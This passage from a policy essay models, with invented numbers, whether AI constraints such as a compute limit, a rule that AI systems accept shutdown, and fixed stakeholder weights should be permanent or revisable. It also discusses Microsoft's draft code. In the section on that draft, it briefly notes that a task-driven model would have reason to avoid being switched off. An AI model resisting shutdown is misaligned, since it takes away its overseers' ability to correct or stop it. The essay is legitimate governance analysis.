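Governments could impose a revisable limit first and make it permanent only if it passes a review. With a perfect review, this is worth 80, which is the 70 from waiting plus an early benefit of 10. With the lenient review described earlier, which passes one flawed limit in five, it is worth 74, while waiting alone with that review is worth 64.

A trial also postpones permanence until governments have better evidence for it. Assuming r is zero, permanence is better than revisability before the lenient review only if w is above 43 percent. A limit that passes the review has a 92 percent chance of being sound, which lowers the threshold to about 9 percent. But if a flawed limit would do 1,000 units of harm, the threshold after the review is still 86 percent, so governments should nearly always keep such a limit revisable.

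Legislators have long used trial periods. In 1705 England introduced a law, initially limited to three years, that released honest bankrupts from their debts. Parliament extended it several times and incorporated it into a new statute in 1732. The first federal bankruptcy law in the United States, passed in 1800, was meant to last five years. Many people thought it favored merchants over farmers, and Congress repealed it after three.

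That early repeal may have been right, but groups can also end trials too soon. *The Option to Wait in Collective Decisions* (Messner and Polborn, 2008) cites a study by Strulovici in which voters always stop experimenting sooner than would be best for the group.

Messner and Polborn's model can help in choosing a rule for the final vote. In the model, a group decides whether to start an irreversible project now or postpone the decision. Each voter knows whether the project would help or hurt them today, but not whether it will later. A supermajority requirement stops many bad projects. It can also make voters more willing to accept a good project now, because they know it may not win enough votes later. When all project costs are equally likely, the best requirement is generally between about 64 percent and two-thirds.

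The option to postpone a decision can make a group worse off, though it never does this to a single decision-maker. Voters may put off a project that would help most people because each wants to find out first whether they will be among the losers. For the same reason, states might repeatedly extend the trial of a sound limit, leaving it open to wrongful repeal. A fixed date for the final vote would help, but governments would also have to decide whether the limit becomes permanent or lapses if the vote produces no result. The first default could lock in a flaw, and the second could end a sound limit.

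### Permanence in one domain at a time

Governments may be much surer about some parts of a rule than others. Suppose the computation limit covers two domains of equal importance, and governments are 95 percent sure that it is sound for models that design pathogens but only 45 percent sure for other models. Their average confidence is still 70 percent, so making the whole limit permanent is still worth 50. If r and w are both 20 percent, keeping the whole limit revisable is worth 60. Making only the pathogen part permanent and keeping the rest revisable is worth 67.5.

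Making constraints permanent only in domains where governments are confident in them removes the risk of wrongful repeal there, while letting governments correct mistakes in other domains. They could make constraints permanent in more domains as evidence accumulates, although what they learn from one domain may not apply to the next.

A permanent ban on one domain fails if governments cannot separate that domain from others. A general-purpose model that helps researchers design vaccines may also help someone design a pathogen, so a permanent ban on one use could also block the other. If governments drew the boundary too narrowly, developers could train a dangerous model under another description. The boundary would be part of the permanent rule, so nobody could redraw it later. Governments therefore need to be confident that they have defined the domain correctly, as well as that it is dangerous.

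## Two worked cases: a shutdown rule and fixed weights for stakeholders

Once governments have defined a domain, they can compare all their choices in one calculation. Two invented rules serve as examples. The first requires AI systems to accept shutdown by authorized people. The second permanently fixes how much weight AI systems must give to the preferences of each group of stakeholders, meaning everyone the systems' decisions affect, such as a hospital's patients, its staff and the taxpayers who fund it.

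### One formula for each choice

The two cases share four inputs, so any difference in the results comes from the other six.

| Input | Symbol | Shutdown rule | Fixed weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good that a sound rule does | G | 100 | 100 |
| Benefit in the first period | B | 10 | 10 |
| Cost of a catastrophe | L | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Chance of wrongful repeal | w | 10% | 10% |
| Chance that the rule is flawed | p | 5% | 40% |
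| Loss if a flawed rule stays forever | F | 200 | 500 |
| Hazard in the first period | h | 5% | 1% |
| Share of the hazard that binding removes | s | 80% | 20% |
| Chance that a flaw survives review | r | 20% | 10% |
| Harm from wrongful repeal, beyond losing G | C | 300 | 0 |

Let H = (1 − s)h, the hazard that remains under the rule. The choices are then worth:

- Bind permanently now: B + (1 − H)[(1 − p)G − pF] − HL
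- Bind revisably now: B + (1 − H)[(1 − p)((1 − w)G − wC) − prF] − HL
- Wait for a review, then bind permanently if the rule passes: (1 − h)[(1 − p)G − prF] − hL
- Never bind: −hL

The square brackets contain the rule's later effects, which count only if no catastrophe comes first. If the bracket for waiting is negative, governments should reject the rule even after it passes review, and waiting is worth no more than never binding. With the computation limit's numbers and no hazard, the formulas again give 50 for binding permanently and 70 for waiting for a perfect review.

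Subtracting the second formula from the first shows that permanence is better than revisability when

(1 − p) × w × (G + C) > p × (1 − r) × F.

The left side is the expected loss from wrongful repeal, and the right side is the expected harm that repealing flawed rules would prevent. The hazard appears on neither side because both kinds of rule remove the same share of it in the first period. It matters only if a greater hazard also makes wrongful repeal more harmful.

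| Choice | Shutdown rule | Fixed weights |
|---|---|---|
| Bind permanently now | 84 | −137 |
| Bind revisably now | 54 | 36 |
| Wait for a review | 38 | 30 |
| Never bind | −50 | −10 |

### A rule that AI systems must accept shutdown

A shutdown rule is a better candidate for permanence than most rules because it keeps other choices open. People who can switch a system off can still correct its training or replace another rule that turned out badly. The example therefore assumes only a 5 percent chance that the shutdown rule is flawed. Some chance remains because a system that runs a power grid might obey an order to stop when stopping would do the most harm.

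Wrongful repeal causes 300 units of extra harm because people come to rely on the rule. By the time a later government repeals it, people may have put AI systems in charge of hospitals and weapons because they expected to be able to switch them off.

A permanent rule leaves a hazard of 1 percent, so it is worth 10 + 0.99 × (95 − 10) − 10, or about 84. Making the rule revisable cuts the expected loss from a flaw from 10 to 2, but it also lowers the expected gain from a sound rule from 95 to 57, because each wrongful repeal loses 400 units in all. A revisable rule is therefore worth about 54. Governments that wait avoid wrongful repeal but face the full 5 percent hazard, an expected loss of 50 units, so waiting is worth 0.95 × 93 − 50, or about 38.

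The next table changes one input at a time.

| Input | Value used | A revisable rule becomes best if it is |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of wrongful repeal | 10% | below 2.1% |
| Chance that the rule is flawed | 5% | above 20% |
| Loss if a flawed rule stays forever | 200 | above 950 |
| Harm from wrongful repeal | 300 | (no value is enough) |
| Hazard, or share of it removed | 5%, 80% | (no value is enough) |

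Smaller changes can reverse the ranking if they happen together. A revisable rule would be slightly better if the chance of wrongful repeal were halved to 5 percent and the chance of a flaw rose to 12 percent, though neither change would be enough alone. No value of C reverses the ranking, but C greatly affects the size of permanence's lead. If wrongful repeal did no harm beyond losing the rule's benefits, permanence would be ahead by only 1.5 units instead of 30.

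The hazard mostly affects which option ranks second. If it were below about 3.2 percent, waiting would be better than a revisable rule, though still worse than a permanent one. Governments could also try the rule out and make it permanent after a review. That would be worth 92 if a sound rule always survived the trial, but if the chance of losing it were more than 2.1 percent, it would be better to make the rule permanent immediately.

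Opponents of a permanent shutdown rule can point out that it serves whoever seizes authority. A general who took over a government could switch off the AI systems that people relied on to resist, and nobody could ever train those systems to refuse. If this helped a dictatorship last, an estimated loss of 200 units would be much too low. A 5 percent chance may also be too low, because the rule lasts forever. A 0.25 percent chance each year that the wrong people gain control becomes 22 percent over a century.

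Both changes seem to favor a revisable rule, but a dictator who benefits from the rule will not repeal it. If nobody ever repealed a flawed shutdown rule, a permanent rule would be better than a revisable one however large the loss, because repeal could only remove sound rules. The objection is a better argument for having no such rule. With a loss of 1,000 units, having no rule is better than having a permanent one if the chance of a flaw is above about 14 percent.

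Much therefore depends on who counts as authorized. Governments could make the duty to accept shutdown permanent but leave the list of authorized people open to revision, and require several independent officials to agree on each order. This would make authority harder to seize, although anyone who gained control of the list would also control shutdown. Limiting the rule to shutdown also helps, because a dictator who can only turn systems off has much less power than one whose orders the systems must carry out.

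### Microsoft's draft code

Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* (2026), published as a draft on September 14, includes a shutdown rule for the models the company develops itself. According to the journalist Kathy Gibson's *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code* (2026), models must not resist correction, modification or complete shutdown by authorized people. They must also hold any AI systems to which they delegate work to at least the same safety limits, and those systems must honor shutdown instructions. Otherwise, a model could stop when told to but leave those systems running.

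Reuters' *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026) reports that, under the draft, a model that breaks the code has failed. The aim is to stop AI from going to dangerous lengths to accomplish a task. A model whose only goal was to finish its task would have a reason to avoid being switched off.

Users and the businesses that deploy the models cannot override the code's red lines, but Microsoft can revise them. It opened the draft to six weeks of public consultation and plans to use a revised version to guide its models from 2027. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) argues more generally that governance "cannot remain static" as AI advances, and describes how the company reworked its internal standard to make the requirements easier to adapt.

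Like OpenAI's model specification, the code hardly binds the company that wrote it, and Microsoft might face pressure to weaken it if rivals sold less obedient systems that got more done. The code also covers only Microsoft's models. In the example, a revisable shutdown rule is better than waiting only if it removes about half of the hazard, which no single developer could do. But that threshold assumes that wrongful repeal does 300 units of extra harm, and the harm would probably be smaller if one company dropped its rule while others kept theirs.

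### Fixed weights for stakeholders

An AI system that allocates hospital beds or plans a railway has to balance the interests of different groups. If the weights were permanent, everyone would know in advance how the system will do this, and new governments couldn't change it to favor their supporters. Groups might also be less desperate to control powerful AI, which is why the example assumes that the rule removes a fifth of the hazard.

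But people's views about who counts, and for how much, have changed a great deal. The US Constitution of 1787 counted an enslaved person as three-fifths of a free one when it allotted seats in Congress, which gave slaveholding states more power and enslaved people none. Removing the clause took a civil war and a constitutional amendment. If a machine had enforced the clause permanently, even a war and an amendment might not have removed it. A 40 percent chance that today's weights are flawed does not seem too high.

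With these inputs, permanent weights have an expected later value of 60 − 200 = −140. Adding the early benefit and subtracting the remaining hazard brings the total to about −137, far worse than doing nothing. If governments can repeal the weights, and do repeal nine in ten flawed sets, the expected later value becomes 54 − 20 = 34 and the rule is worth about 36, compared with about 30 for waiting.

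| Input | Value used | Change that reverses the ranking | Best choice after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of wrongful repeal | 10% | above 20% | Wait |
| Benefit in the first period | 10 | below 3.9 | Wait |
| Harm from wrongful repeal | 0 | above about 100 | Wait |
| Chance that a flaw survives | 10% | above 33% | No rule |
| Chance that the weights are flawed | 40% | below 2.2% | Bind permanently |
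| Loss if flawed weights stay forever | 500 | below 17 | Bind permanently |

The case against making the weights permanent is very robust. Even if later governments were certain to repeal sound weights, a revisable rule would be worth −18, compared with −137 for a permanent one. The case for adopting revisable weights now instead of waiting is much weaker, because it depends on a small early benefit and a low chance of wrongful repeal.

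The results for waiting may also be too favorable. The example assumes that a review catches nine flaws in ten, but many flaws in the weights would be moral mistakes that people take decades to recognize. If a review passed 30 percent of flawed weights, adopting weights that had passed it would be worth nothing on average. For the same reason, governments should hesitate to make the weights permanent after a trial. In the example, doing so is worth 42, more than keeping them revisable, if no sound weights are lost along the way. But the advantage disappears if a single review misses more than 13 percent of flaws while the continuing power to repeal misses only 10 percent.

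Supporters of permanent weights can reasonably reply that minorities need protection most when a majority wants to stop counting their interests, and that a majority can use any repeal procedure it controls. The example assumes that wrongful repeal only loses the rule's benefits, but repealing equal treatment could also lead to persecution. Even so, the extra harm would have to exceed 2,900 units for permanent weights to be better than revisable ones, and at that level permanent weights would still be worse than having no rule.

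A narrower rule would address part of this argument. Governments could permanently require that every group's preferences get some weight, and leave the exact weights open to revision. Suppose removing this minimum would do 300 units of extra harm, and the other inputs except the chance of a flaw stayed the same. A permanent minimum would then be better than a revisable one if governments were at least 92 percent sure it was sound. They would still have to define a group, and a permanent definition could exclude people or other beings that nobody had thought about.

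### Invented probabilities and missing scales

Nobody has measured any of these inputs. No government has ever adopted a permanent shutdown rule, so the 10 percent chance of wrongful repeal is not based on any record. A supporter of permanence could defend 10 percent and an opponent 1 percent, and each would get the answer they wanted from a formula that looked neutral.

One remedy is breakeven analysis, which Gibson and Tang include among the methods for assessing AI regulation when ordinary cost-benefit analysis is too difficult. Analysts calculate how large an input has to be to change the decision, as in the tables above, and others judge whether it is that large. People who disagree about the shutdown rule can then ask whether the chance of wrongful repeal is above 2.1 percent, which is easier than agreeing on an exact figure, but that threshold is correct only if the other inputs are.

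Another problem is that the calculation for a shutdown rule adds deaths, lost freedom and lost medical progress together on a common scale of "units". Two people who agree on every fact could still disagree about how many units to assign to a lasting dictatorship, because they value freedom differently.

To estimate whether a rule that fixes stakeholders' weights is flawed, governments need to know how much each group should count, which is the question the rule is supposed to settle. Suppose a set of weights would benefit older people by 200 units and harm younger people by 300. The rule does 100 units of net harm if both groups count equally, but 100 units of net good if older people count twice as much. An analyst can make this choice visible by reporting gains and losses separately for each group and checking whether the decision changes under several sets of weights.

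### Options that nobody exercises

The value of waiting and the value of a revisable rule both depend on people eventually making a decision. *What Is Not a Real Option* (Adner and Levinthal, 2004) examines what happens in companies when people don't. A company that invests in stages is supposed to limit its losses by abandoning projects that go badly. Adner and Levinthal argue that the company's flexibility comes from this ability to abandon projects, and that splitting a large payment into smaller ones provides none by itself.

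Abandoning a project is hard partly because nobody can prove that it has failed. A test may show that engineers missed a technical goal by a certain date, or that one group of customers disliked the product, but it can't rule out that more time, more money or different customers would have helped. Most projects also lack the fixed expiry date of a financial option, so managers can keep negotiating over when to stop. An analyst who assumes a long life for the option then gives it a higher value, even though the lack of a deadline makes a timely decision less likely.

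Executives with many projects can see each one as an option to drop, but a manager whose career depends on a single project has good reason to keep it alive. Staff at one technology company used the phrase "death row" for projects that kept surviving after the company had formally decided to end them. Adner and Levinthal conclude that a valuation based on clear-cut abandonment can be seriously misleading if abandonment is unlikely or likely to come late.

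When a government postpones a rule on AI, officials who want to avoid the decision can always ask for another year of research, because a review can never prove that no future AI system will be dangerous or that no better wording exists. Adner (2007), in *Real Options and Resource Reallocation Processes*, adds that it may be rational for people to escalate a commitment once they have sunk costs in it. For example, a government that has already paid for enforcement hardware may find it cheaper to keep a mediocre rule than to design another.

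This matters much more for fixed weights than for the shutdown rule. The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Real Options Analysis Could Help Improve Regulatory Decisions* cites a Deloitte estimate that 67.4 percent of US regulations have never been updated. Many of those may have needed no change. But if flawed weights survived that often, a revisable rule would be worth −78 instead of 36, so governments should have no rule. The value of a revisable shutdown rule would fall only from 54 to 50, because the shutdown rule is less likely to be flawed.

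Adner and Levinthal suggest that companies set narrow goals, milestones and strict deadlines in advance. Governments could likewise set dates for their decisions and use the if-then commitments that Winter and Bullock suggest. However, this discipline can end a project that fails at its original goal but reveals something better. Reviewers who may only accept or reject a computation limit might ignore evidence for a safer way to train models. In *Real options and real tradeoffs* (2004), Adner and Levinthal replied that critics who saw abandonment as an implementation problem, solvable by good management, had overlooked the trade-off between exploring widely and being able to stop. A government that makes stopping easier will have to explore less widely, and so will learn less.

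### Robust decision-making

Researchers associated with the RAND Corporation, a policy research organization, developed another approach, called robust decision-making, for situations of "deep uncertainty", in which people don't know, or can't agree on, the probabilities or how actions lead to results. Analysts start from a proposed policy instead of a forecast, and they don't look for the best choice under one set of probabilities. They simulate how the policy would perform in many possible futures, look for the conditions in which it does badly, and then try to improve it.

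The goal is a policy that performs reasonably well across many futures, even if it is not the best in the most likely one. One measure is regret, the difference between what a choice yields in a given future and what the best available choice would have yielded. The table applies this measure to the shutdown rule in four futures.

| Future | Permanent | Revisable | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs as before | 84 | 54 | 38 |
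| Chance of wrongful repeal is 1% | 84 | 88 | 38 |
| A flawed rule costs 2,000 | −5 | 37 | 21 |
| Both changes | −5 | 70 | 21 |
| Largest regret | 75 | 30 | 50 |

Permanence was the best choice in the original calculation, but it has the largest possible regret. A revisable rule is never more than 30 units worse than the best choice, so a government that wanted to limit its regret would choose it. A government that maximized expected value might still choose permanence. If it kept the 10 percent chance of wrongful repeal and thought there was a one in ten chance that a flawed rule would cause a loss of 2,000 units, permanence would be worth about 75 units and a revisable rule 53.

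Robust decision-making still requires judgment, because somebody has to choose the futures. Suppose analysts add one in which wrongful repeal does 2,000 units of extra harm instead of 300. A revisable rule would then be worth −105, and its maximum regret would rise to about 190. Waiting would have the smallest maximum regret, at 50. An analyst could therefore influence the result by leaving out an inconvenient future, just as they could by choosing a convenient probability.

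The method is more useful for improving a policy than for ranking a fixed list. The permanent shutdown rule does badly where a flaw is ruinous, so governments might look for ways to limit the damage from a flaw, such as requiring several independent people to approve a shutdown. The revisable rule does badly where repeal is harmful, so a long notice period before repeal takes effect could help. The method is most helpful when people have many policies to choose from and the consequences are too complicated to work out by hand. If they agree on the probabilities, an ordinary expected-value calculation is usually enough.

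### US guidance on real options

The US Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal rulemaking, advises regulators on when to use this kind of analysis in a document called Circular A-4. In a 2023 draft, OMB suggested treating a regulation as a real option in some situations, particularly when irreversibility matters to the analysis, as with an endangered species, or when the timing of economic developments is central to the costs and benefits. It also warned that delay may be especially costly when a regulation protects against irreversible harm. A permanent rule on AI would meet both conditions, and the warning would also apply.

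The Center for Growth and Opportunity, a research center at Utah State University, thought the draft too narrow and argued that agencies should use real-options analysis much more widely, because governments seldom repeal regulations. Agencies would have to explain how easily they could revoke a rule, how uncertain its effects were, and what they might gain by waiting. The center also quoted the legal scholar Yoon-Ho Alex Lee, who argues that if two reversible rules have similar expected benefits, regulators should prefer the one with more uncertain effects, since they can keep it if it works well and repeal it if it doesn't. This argument fails if nobody repeals bad rules, and it does not apply to permanent constraints.

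The final version, OMB's *Circular A-4* (2023), also covered decisions to rescind or modify existing regulations. That requirement makes sense for any revisable constraint, because wrongly repealing a rule can do as much damage as a flawed rule. But OMB withdrew that version in February 2025, fifteen months after issuing it, and reinstated the 2003 version. The older circular also counts the benefit of delaying an irreversible decision as a cost of acting immediately, and tells agencies to examine the harm that delay might cause.

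Dudley (2025), in *Ensuring Durability and Objectivity in Regulatory Analysis*, had warned that the 2023 changes might not last because they seemed designed to favor one administration's policies. Dudley contrasts them with President Clinton's 1993 executive order, which requires agencies to analyze major regulations. Any later president could have revoked it "with the stroke of a pen", but it has survived more than 30 years with only minor amendments. Dudley attributes this to principles that administrations of both parties could accept. One long-lived order is little evidence of how often others survive. But if a shutdown rule had broad enough support to keep its chance of wrongful repeal below 2.1 percent, governments would do better to keep it revisable.
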